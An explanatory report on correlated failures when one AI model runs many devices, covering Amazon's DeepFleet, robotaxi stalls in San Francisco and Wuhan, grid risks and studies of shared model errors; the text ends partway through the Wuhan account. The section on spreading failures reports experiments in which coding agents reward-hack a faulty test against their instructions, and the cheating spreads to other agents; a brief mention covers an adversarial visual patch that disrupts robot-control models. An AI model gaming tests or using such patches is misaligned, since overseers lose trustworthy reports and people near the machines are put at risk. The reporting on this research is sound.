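# Correlated failures when one AI model controls millions of physical devices

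## What does it mean for one AI model to control a fleet of devices?

A fleet is a large number of physical devices, such as cars, warehouse robots or heating systems, that one operator or maker runs through shared software. That software may include an AI model, which is a neural network that engineers train on recorded data and use to choose what the devices do next. Each device may run an identical copy of the model, or a central computer may run it and send out instructions. In both cases the devices share one model, so a single fault in it can stop or misdirect many of them within the same few minutes. Engineers call the general problem correlated failure, and they studied it in power stations and aircraft long before vehicles used neural networks.

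How much of the problem is due to AI depends on which parts of a device's behaviour come from the learned model and which come from ordinary hand-written software. Publicity often blurs this distinction. Amazon's warehouses are a useful example because the company has published a fairly detailed account of what its model does.

### From a customer's order to a turning wheel

On an Amazon storage floor, low robots dock under shelving units called pods, lift them and carry them to workstations, where items are added or removed. *DeepFleet* (2025), an Amazon Robotics paper on neural networks that forecast these robots' movements, represents the floor as a graph of locations connected by one-way links that robots may travel along. It describes each robot at a given moment by its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying anything.

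Suppose a customer orders a kettle. A central coordinator issues a task to fetch the pod that holds the kettle and bring it to a workstation. A robot works out its position from markers on the floor and reports it. Planning software then picks a route and, at each step, one of a few actions: drive forward some number of locations, turn by 90 or 180 degrees, load, unload, or wait. The robot's own controller converts the action into current for the wheel motors or the lift. When the robot reaches its next location, it reports again, and the cycle repeats until the kettle arrives.

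Between the report and the plan, DeepFleet forecasts how the robots will move. It is a set of four neural networks that Amazon trained on movement data from hundreds of thousands of robots. The most accurate one predicts a robot's next action from the state of that robot, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor markers and the 100 nearest objects. To build a forecast, the program predicts the next action of every robot on the floor, uses fixed rules to calculate their new states, and repeats the process. If the forecast shows a jam forming in an aisle, the planner can route the next robot another way.

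Amazon tested the networks on seven days of data from seven floors that it had kept out of training. In 60-second forecasts, the best network's predicted paths were on average 8.68 metres from the real ones, even after the testers aligned the two in time as closely as they could. Its estimate of the share of time that robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4%. A forecast that is almost nine metres off can't be used to prevent collisions between robots, but it is quite useful for planning traffic.

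It is less clear how much of the steering DeepFleet now does. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, written by company researchers, says the system can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, making the fleet 10% more efficient. But it ends by describing congestion forecasts as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal, and the technical paper also treats warehouse applications as work in progress. The company's press announcement, which appeared in Field Technologies Online as *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025), went further, promising that DeepFleet would coordinate robot movement across the whole network. The researchers' account deserves more weight. They explain that Amazon wanted a learned forecast partly because its planning algorithms already use all the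 available computing time, leaving none for a detailed simulation. By that account, the planning algorithms still choose the moves, using DeepFleet's forecasts as one input.

### Correlated failure, common cause and trigger

Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if each device failed independently. Take a warehouse with 1,000 robots, each with a 1% chance of stopping in any given hour. If the stoppages are independent, about 10 robots stop in a typical hour, with a standard deviation of roughly 3, and 50 almost never stop in the same hour. Suppose instead that all 1,000 stop together in one hour out of every hundred and never otherwise. The average is still 10 per hour, but the warehouse now has some hours with no working robots. Each robot's maintenance record looks the same in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference by studying robots one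 at a time.

Even weak correlation matters in a large fleet. For n devices that each fail with probability p, the variance in the number of failures is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two devices. With 1,000 robots that each have a 1% chance of failing, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 11, which raises the standard deviation from about 3 robots to about 10.

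A common cause is a single fault, event or command that makes many devices fail. A trigger is the input or condition that turns a hidden weakness into a failure. For example, a driving model might be bad at following snow-covered lane markings, but in a warm city this weakness could go unnoticed for years. The first snowfall is the trigger, and it affects every car the model drives in the city on the same morning.

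Devices can also fail together because they get in each other's way. The DeepFleet paper lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves among the effects that arise when hundreds of robots share a floor. One robot with a broken wheel can hold up dozens of working robots behind it. This is also a correlated failure, but changing the software on half the robots would do little to clear the blockage.

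### Four things a fleet can share

"They all run the same AI" can mean several different things, and each allows a different sort of simultaneous failure.

Devices may share model weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. Copies with the same weights have the same hidden errors and give essentially the same output for the same input, but they seldom receive the same input at the same moment. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as repeatedly meeting situations they have "no script to handle". Most of these encounters will involve one car on one street. Shared weights can therefore cause the same mistake to recur across a fleet, but the mistakes happen at the same time only when the trigger is widespread, such as snow.

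A central service is anything a device must reach to work normally, such as a task coordinator, a map server or a model that runs in a data centre. If the service goes down, every device that depends on it loses access at once, regardless of what its sensors detect or which model it has on board. Each device might then stop, finish its current task or carry on alone, depending on the fallback that engineers built into it.

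A central service can also be a team of people. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on running large robotics models for factory fleets, describes plants where general-purpose robots do known tasks and human operators handle the exceptions. Robotaxi companies employ teleoperators, who assist cars remotely. A team that easily handles ten requests a minute will fall behind if a thousand arrive at once, so the service can fail from overload even when all its equipment works. When many vehicles stop at once, as driverless taxis have in Wuhan and San Francisco, the cause could be an outage or an overload.

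The update channel is how a maker sends new software or new weights to devices over a network. Engineers call this an over-the-air update. A faulty update can break machines that were working, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did to millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Devices fail in the order in which they install the update, so the number that fail together depends largely on how fast the maker sends it.

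The last case is fixed settings, meaning the thresholds, timetables and other numbers that engineers choose in advance. Ten thousand car chargers set to start at midnight will all switch on at once, each working as designed. *Cybersecurity Threats to Power Grid Operations from the Demand-Side Response Ecosystem* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists misconfiguration, coding errors and outside signals among the ways smart appliances could unexpectedly act together without an attacker.

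Amazon's warehouses show why engineers might not want identical settings everywhere. Tokekar (2026), in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, reports that the best software parameters for one robot floor may not suit another, since layout, robot count and storage density all differ. Engineers have had to search for good values at each site using slow, resource-intensive simulations. Tokekar's method makes small changes to the parameters while the system runs, measures the effect on throughput, and adjusts them accordingly. It is meant to improve efficiency, but it also leaves the floors with less in common. Copying one set of values to every site would save effort, but those values could be wrong at many sites simultaneously.

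The devices in a fleet usually share more than a model. A robotaxi company may run the same weights on all its cars, send updates through one channel and have one team of remote staff support every car. If many of the cars stop at once, the fact that they all ran the same model isn't enough to show that the model was at fault.

### How big the fleets are, and where a learned model is in charge

Wilkins (2026) reported in October, in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*, that Amazon has more than a million robots. The company had announced its millionth in June 2025, when its network included more than 300 facilities. The total includes very different machines. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), relays an interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business. Dresser said that most of the robots move and transport goods, and that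 only a few thousand are arms that can grasp a product or a parcel.

Learned models have a more direct role in controlling Amazon's robot arms. For Robin, an arm that picks up parcels, Amazon trained a model on records of real grasps to estimate the chance that a given grasp will succeed. Choosing grasps this way raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%. Vulcan, an arm that reaches into crowded shelves, made 5,157 attempts to extract an item between January and March 2025 and succeeded in 4,690, or 90.9%. People took over about 19.4% of the requests because the system could not find a workable plan. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026. For now, according to the published evidence, hand-written planning software makes the choices for Amazon's largest group of robots, and a learned model picks the action for a far smaller group.

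A learned model has much more authority in a robotaxi. Trained onboard networks interpret the sensors, predict what other road users will do and help plan the car's path. These fleets are small by comparison. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and notes that the company will need teleoperators as well as cars. General-purpose factory robots are at an even earlier stage. *ROSA*'s example is the humanoids that Figure AI has placed in BMW plants to handle sheet metal.

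Fleets of smart thermostats, home batteries and car chargers are harder to measure, because one controller can command only some of the units in people's homes. Lakshminarayana and colleagues describe who can reach such an appliance. The manufacturer can connect to it to monitor it and update its built-in software. A separate company may control it for demand response, which means changing electricity use in response to a signal such as a price or a grid operator's request. That company can switch the appliance directly or influence its use through tariffs, and the household should be able to override the command. A single charger can therefore belong to two fleets of different sizes, one for updates and another for daily switching. None of this requires a learned model, since a price threshold or a timetable is enough to make many appliances act together.

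Among warehouse robots and robotaxis, no single AI model is publicly known to control millions of devices today. Amazon calls itself the world's largest operator of mobile robots, so a bigger warehouse fleet elsewhere is unlikely, and even Amazon's has fewer than millions. DeepFleet is the nearest case, though its networks mostly forecast rather than control. The answer is less certain for privately owned cars with driver assistance. A carmaker can send one trained network to a very large number of vehicles, although the human driver remains responsible, so the answer depends on how many cars have the same version active. For home energy devices, it depends on whether a model or a simple rule issues the commands.

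### The power grid in brief

Home devices matter here mainly because of the electricity they draw. Alternating current reverses direction at a steady rate, called the grid frequency, of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it strays too far, equipment can trip or be damaged. The heavy spinning parts of conventional generators store energy, called inertia, which slows any change in frequency. Operators also keep spare capacity, called reserve, ready to close a sudden gap between supply and demand.

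The speed of a change in demand matters as much as its size. Lakshminarayana and colleagues explain that inertia is the only defence if the change takes less than a second. If it takes between tens of seconds and a minute, batteries and other fast sources can respond, and over several minutes the operator can bring more generators into use. Solar panels and wind turbines do not naturally supply inertia, so frequency changes faster after a disturbance on grids where they have replaced fossil-fuel plants.

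Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after it loses any single component, such as a power station or a transmission line. If a loss is too large for the reserves, operators or automatic relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding. Planners have no reason to list a heat pump as a component under this rule, but one command to a large enough fleet of heat pumps could shift demand by as much as a power station's output.

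## Do copies of the same model fail together?

Copies of one AI model that receive the same input fail together far more often than they would by chance, but researchers have published much less about how often deployed copies receive the same input. This matters because a grid can absorb the loss of a few heat pumps, and a city can cope with a few stalled taxis, but many failures at once cause trouble.

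### The arithmetic for a million devices

Suppose that each of N devices fails on a given day with probability p, and that any two of them have a correlation of r, which runs from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for devices that always fail together. The share of the fleet that fails in a day has a variance of

p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N].

This is the earlier formula for the number of failures, divided by N² to turn it into a share. As the fleet grows, the term containing N shrinks because independent failures average out, but the r on its own doesn't shrink.

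If each of a million devices has a probability p = 0.001 of failing on a given day, an average of 1,000 will fail each day. Correlation between failures doesn't change that average, but it greatly changes the spread around it.

| Correlation r | Standard deviation (devices per day) | Independent devices that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 45 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
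| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 31,600 | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent devices whose failing share would vary as much from day to day. At a correlation (r) of 0.1, the failing share of a million devices varies as much as that of ten independent ones. If failures are independent, the daily count almost always falls between 900 and 1,100, so the operator can plan repairs around it. At r = 1, all the devices fail together on one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days.

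Tiny correlations matter because a million devices form about 500 billion pairs, and each correlated pair adds a little to the variance in the number of failures. A correlation of one millionth between devices doubles that variance, though it is too weak to detect by comparing two devices. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to teams of language models that vote on an answer. If the models' errors stay correlated, adding more models does not guarantee a more reliable majority.

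A standard deviation of 10,000 around an average of 1,000 means that most days are quiet and a few are very bad, since the number of failures can't go below zero. The correlation doesn't determine how bad those days are. One fleet might have 100,000 devices fail together on one day in every hundred and no failures on other days. Another might have about 900 unrelated failures on an ordinary day but lose all its devices on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Both average 1,000 failures a day and have a correlation of about 0.1. An operator with a tenth of its capacity in reserve would get through every bad day with the first fleet, but would have no devices running on a bad day with the second.

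### Two agents running one model

The most direct test of whether copies fail together used software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a language model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a main experiment of 18,000 missions, with hypotheses and sample sizes registered in advance. Each mission was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. One agent worked on the task and passed its output to another. Ordinary code then checked whether each agent had followed its rules, which avoided the errors an AI judge could introduce.

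In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran the same model, mistral-small-24b. The first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If those failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but they both failed on 36.3%. The second agent failed on 92% of the missions where the first failed and on 1.4% of those where the first succeeded.

The researchers then replaced the second agent's model with a smaller one from the same vendor in 6,000 missions and with one from a different vendor in another 6,000. They compared the pairs by odds ratio, the odds of the second agent failing after the first has failed divided by the odds of it failing after the first has succeeded. The ratio would be 1 if the agents failed independently. It was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for two models from one vendor and 107 for models from different vendors. The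 drop from 784 when the model changed is far too large to be chance, but the further drop from 131 to 107 when the vendor also changed could easily be chance.

Even the weaker correlations were strong. The two models from different vendors failed together on 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Using a second vendor's model as a check would therefore have caught rather few of the first one's failures.

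Some of this comes from how the agents were connected. If the first agent gets an order total wrong, the second receives the wrong number and can fail even if it has no weakness of its own. A supplementary test suggests that much of the second agent's failure rate came from the first agent's errors. When a much stronger model, grok-4.5, did the first step, it failed on only 1.7% of missions, and the failure rate of the mistral-small-24b agent behind it fell from about 37% to 5.9%.

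For that reason, the tests without a handoff are more informative about fleets. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two other arrangements in which the agents received the same mission separately and never saw each other's output, and the copies still failed together. When three agents worked side by side, two running the same model both failed on 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed, compared with 90% in the handoff. Replacing one of the two with a different model reduced the overlap to a little over 60%, and again it made no clear difference whether that model came from the same vendor. The paper does not estimate how much of the 36.3% figure came from the handoff and how much from using the same model. But an overlap of 83% without any contact suggests that the handoff inflated the figure without being the main reason for it.

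The paper acknowledges that the replacement models differed in ability as well as in origin, and the smaller one from the same vendor failed on 51% of missions. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a model that learned different things from the effect of using a better or worse one. Another limitation is that most of the tests used mid-sized open models.

Knowing how pairs of devices fail together is also not enough to calculate how a whole fleet will fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two systems of three components that look identical when the components are examined singly or in pairs. All three components work at the same time 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other. With a million devices, such differences can be far larger, as the two imaginary fleets show.

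### Why copies err on the same things

Copies of a model can have correlated failures even if they don't communicate or behave identically. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open models, using teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Even when the copies answered alone, the correlation between one copy being right and another being right ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. Using the calculation in the last column of the table, 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones.

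Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute the correlation to some questions being harder than others for the model. Suppose a copy answers question k correctly with probability pₖ, and that the copies' answers to any given question are independent. The correlation between copies is then the variance of pₖ across the questions, divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average of pₖ. It would be zero, even between identical copies, if every question were equally hard, and 1 if the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong. To test this explanation, they used it to predict the accuracy of a majority vote for each team size. The predictions were within half a percentage point of the real results on average, which leaves little for any other mechanism to explain. Copies of the two models that reasoned before answering had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the rest.

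The same reasoning applies to two different models, or to a model and the program that checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a version that goes back to the software-reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Let b(x) be the probability that one system makes an error in situation x, and t(x) the probability that another fails to catch it. The probability that an error occurs and goes uncaught is the average of b times the average of t, plus the covariance of b and t. The covariance is positive whenever the situations that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, as Knight and Leveson found with independently written programs. AI models may also have difficulties in common because they learned from overlapping data, descend from the same base model or went through similar training, and Ghanem points out that you can tell little about most of this from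 a vendor's name. That could be why changing vendors had so little effect in the paired-agent experiment, although one model per vendor is too few to tell.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of the question, covering more than 350 language models. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

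Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be no less likely to coincide. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.39 among nine models that graded text, which made the panel worth only slightly more than two independent graders. Some of this agreement may come from the test questions, because bad wording or a tempting wrong option can mislead any reader.

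When many physical devices fail at the same time, the effect depends heavily on whether they make the same mistake. If a thousand home batteries misjudge the evening's demand in random directions, some will charge while others discharge, and much of the effect on the grid will cancel out, but the effects will add up if all the batteries err in the same direction.

### A shared weakness needs a shared trigger

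In all of these experiments, the copies got the same question, but the cars in a fleet are usually in different situations. A shared weakness therefore makes them fail together only when its trigger, such as the first snowfall, reaches many of them at once.

A simple extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between two copies that face the same situation. Suppose that two devices, picked at random, face the same situation a fraction c of the time and unrelated situations otherwise. The unrelated situations add nothing to the covariance, so the correlation across the fleet is

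r = c × ρ.

If the situations never coincide, c is zero and the failures are independent, even though every device runs the same weights. Fortuna and Bertalanič's average of 0.78 can stand in for ρ, purely as an illustration. If the situations coincide one time in a thousand, r is 0.00078, and the standard deviation for the million-device fleet rises from 32 to about 880. The situations would have to coincide about 13% of the time for r to reach the table's correlation of 0.1.

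A widespread event such as a power cut, a common signal such as an electricity price, or a message from the operator to the whole fleet can raise c. In a given fleet, c could be close to zero for months and then close to 1 across an entire city one morning. A long-run average would barely reflect that morning, so an operator needs to work out which events could cause such a rise.

Some faults have triggers so narrow that copies of a model would seldom meet them at the same time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a demonstration that an automated driving system can pass a simulated test and then fail it after the tester rotates the whole scene on the map, even though the vehicles' relative distances and speeds stay the same. A human driver would see the same situation in both tests. If a fault depends on such fine details, two identical cars on the same street might behave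 differently. This makes a mass failure less likely, but it also makes the fault harder to find in testing.

Other triggers can sometimes work across models from different makers, as well as across copies of the same model. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a single visual pattern disrupted several robot-control models, including some that the pattern's designers had not targeted.

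How correlated failures look also depends on the period over which they are counted. Suppose a driving model handles low sun badly. Its cars will fail at dusk, which comes at different times in different cities, so the failures will look strongly correlated in daily counts but much less so in minute-by-minute counts. The daily correlation might be the right measure for a taxi company trying to find enough tow trucks, but it is of little use for an electricity grid, where the first seconds after a disturbance can be decisive.

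### Failures that spread from one agent to another

Copies can also start failing together because they see what other copies do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on this with AI agents that write software. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

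Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with the same weights throughout. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling cheats as rejected only partly helped. In one experiment, 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they could see.

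Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate after three rounds was 12%. The spread also depended on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks.

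This differs from the snowfall case in ways that matter to an operator. No outside event has to reach every agent, because one agent's behaviour triggers its neighbours. The failures build up over several rounds, so there is time to intervene. An engineer who tests one unit alone could miss the problem completely, as the gap between 7% and 94% shows.

Not all models copy a teammate's cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its trials, even though it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. However, Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

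Every task in these experiments was a programming problem, and in most of the experiments the experimenter planted the first cheat. For something similar to happen among physical machines, they would need to share examples of what other machines did and whether it worked. The positions and headings that Amazon's warehouse robots report would give other robots nothing to imitate. Vaid's experiments more closely resemble robots that look up earlier solutions in a shared memory, or a fleet that regularly retrains its model on actions that an automatic check has approved.

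### Tests on driving and robot models

There is less direct evidence on physical systems, and much of it comes from simulators. The closest thing to a test of identical cars is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026). Nagao and Machida put five cameras on a simulated car, all within 60 centimetres of its centre, and ran the same small object-detection network on the 2,000 images from each. This is a little like having five copies of a car on one street in slightly different places.

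With the centre camera alone, the network got 19.4% of detections wrong, counting both missed objects and false alarms. It was wrong from all five cameras at once on 9.7%, so small changes in viewpoint halved the errors that remained. But if errors at the centre camera's rate had been independent, all five cameras would have been wrong together on only about 0.03%. Five different networks given the centre camera's image were all wrong on 4.4% of detections. Related networks shared more errors here too. YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, which are from the same family, were both wrong on 15.6%, while FCOS and SSD, which have unrelated designs, were both wrong on 7.1%.

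An older study of image recognition reached a similar result. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked whether a carmaker could prove a car safe by giving it several recognition systems and multiplying their failure rates. They trained networks with different designs, training data and starting weights on simple images, such as handwritten characters. Even the most dissimilar networks had an error correlation of nearly 0.60, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often they fail together. Handwritten characters are very different from traffic scenes, but the study gives no reason to expect independent failures on harder images.

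Research on complete driving models usually reports average scores, which are less useful for judging whether models fail in the same situations. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two models on 100 simulated scenarios with road works, jaywalkers and partly hidden pedestrians or cyclists. One model's driving score fell from 94.70 on a standard benchmark to 39.95, and the other's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. Both handled work zones poorly, a hazard that has also led Waymo to issue a recall. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that two other driving models had already detected the threat in about 96% of their simulated collisions, so they failed mostly in how they responded. These results suggest that different models have similar weak spots. To show that the models fail together, researchers would also need to report which scenarios both models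 failed.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) adds some supporting evidence from a real robot arm rather than a simulator. The arm's failures followed recognisable patterns instead of occurring at random. Every control model sometimes got stuck repeating a movement or had an unstable grip, but the models differed widely in how well they recovered. If a fleet's errors follow patterns like these, copies of the same model will tend to make the same error in the same situation.

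The mechanism behind correlated failures in text should also apply to physical devices, because it requires only that some situations are harder than others for a given model. The camera experiment shows the effect in images. The size of the correlation may differ, however. The agents in the main paired experiment failed on more than a third of their missions, whereas a usable car or heat pump has to fail very rarely, and a correlation measured at one failure rate need not hold at another. Unlike copies of a language model, which can receive identical text, two cars never receive exactly the same camera image. A car also gets many chances to correct itself, since a pedestrian it misses in one frame may be obvious in the next. These differences would probably make ρ lower for machines than for chatbots answering exam questions, though the shared errors across five cameras suggest that it would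 still be far above zero.

Experiments on isolated copies cannot measure c, because it depends on where the devices are and what reaches them at the same time. An operator could estimate r without the decomposition by comparing the day-to-day spread of failures in its own records with the spread that independence predicts. This would reveal the correlation within a year or so in the fleet that loses a tenth of its devices every hundred days, but the fleet that fails completely once in 27 years would look almost perfectly independent until it failed.

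## What happened when driverless taxis stopped all at once?

Large numbers of driverless taxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, and in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The cars in both cities use learned models to drive, but the public evidence doesn't show that a model misjudged the road in either case. In San Francisco, cars were waiting for remote staff to answer their requests. In Wuhan, they probably lost contact with a central service, although nobody appears to have published a final finding. By contrast, Waymo's June 2026 recall involved a fault in the driving software of every car, but there were only 13 known failures in two months.

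### San Francisco: a queue for human help

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to a timeline from the utility PG&E reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the area, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay home.

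Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that it programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can safely cross, then waits at the junction for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

For the first few hours of the blackout, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling some of them back because its depots had also lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It reopened the next day, except in areas still without power.

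Waymo has not explained why the requests surged two hours after the outage peaked. The sun sets just before five in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have made the cars less certain, but this is a guess. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, Waymo called the checks a precaution from its early deployment. It said they had worked in smaller outages and that it was adapting them to the fleet's current scale.

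Some queueing arithmetic shows how a service like this can go from comfortable to hopeless quite suddenly. Suppose that 800 cars share a remote team that can answer 10 requests a minute. If each car normally asks for help once every four hours, the team gets about three requests a minute and nobody waits long. Now suppose that a blackout makes each car ask after every 40 minutes of driving. The cars would send 20 requests a minute if they never had to wait, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are standing still that the rest send just 10 requests a minute. With N cars, a driving time D between requests and an answering rate μ, the average wait W then satisfies N = μ(D + W), which gives

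W = N/μ − D = 800/10 − 40 = 40 minutes.

Each car now spends as long waiting as driving, so half the fleet is stationary at any moment. If each car had needed help every 100 minutes, the team would have received eight requests a minute and the waits would have stayed short. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has refused to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car. But the same arithmetic applies to any fleet whose devices stop and wait for a person, including factory robots.

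Stopped cars can also lengthen the queue by causing new problems for the cars behind them. Waymo acknowledged that some of the day's stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals and may have resulted from congestion or other drivers' erratic behavior.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode "entirely foreseeable" and later, in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, an "operational management failure". Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*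 (2025) that regulators need rules for how companies use remote staff.

### Did 1,500 cars stall?

Waymo's filing on the power outage lists 1,593 "stoppage events", the regulator's term for a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. One car can have several. The filing counts 829 Waymo vehicles that spent any time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the average was about 1.9 stoppages per car. After a public hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, which is nearly twice the number of Waymo's cars in the area. Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that officials at the hearing cited nearly 1,600 stoppages from Waymo's data, so the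 authority seems to have mistaken stoppages for cars. Waymo has not published the number of different cars that stopped.

Waymo cautioned that the count of stoppages may include cars that could have continued without help, and that only an expert review of each case could settle it. The count may also understate the disruption, because a two-hour stop counts the same as a two-minute one. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's written answer didn't say, and in March the company again declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

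Waymo emphasizes that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove across would presumably count in both this total and the 1,593 stoppages, so the figures don't conflict, and dividing one by the other would not give a failure rate. The crossings are decent evidence that the driving software could handle a dark junction, but the evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published how many needed a human's approval.

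Waymo's and the city's accounts agree on how many cars had to be retrieved. Waymo reported that over 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself, and that staff or others had to collect the rest, about 63 vehicles. The city also gives 63 as the minimum number of cars retrieved by hand. According to Waymo, the collected vehicles included some that had already parked out of the way.

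Waymo and SFCTA differ more over emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative telling regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". In its filing three weeks later, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved themselves. SFCTA counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that started the blackout. Neither Waymo nor SFCTA reported an injury or a collision, and SFCTA did not report whether the ambulance's delay harmed anyone.

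Waymo has since added an alert that tells its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This addresses the queue by reducing requests, but Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity to answer requests.

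The change makes the cars depend less on people and more on the model they share, because it removes a human check from thousands of crossings when conditions are most unusual. If the model misreads some kind of dark junction, its cars will now act on the mistake where they might previously have requested human confirmation. Such mistakes seem to be rare, judging by the 7,000 crossings, and the old arrangement didn't work in a large blackout, so the change is probably a good one overall.

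### Wuhan: what the police confirmed

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had more than 1,000 Apollo Go driverless taxis in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars were blocking the road, according to Caixin (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Witnesses told TechNode that some stood in the fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing (*Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026).

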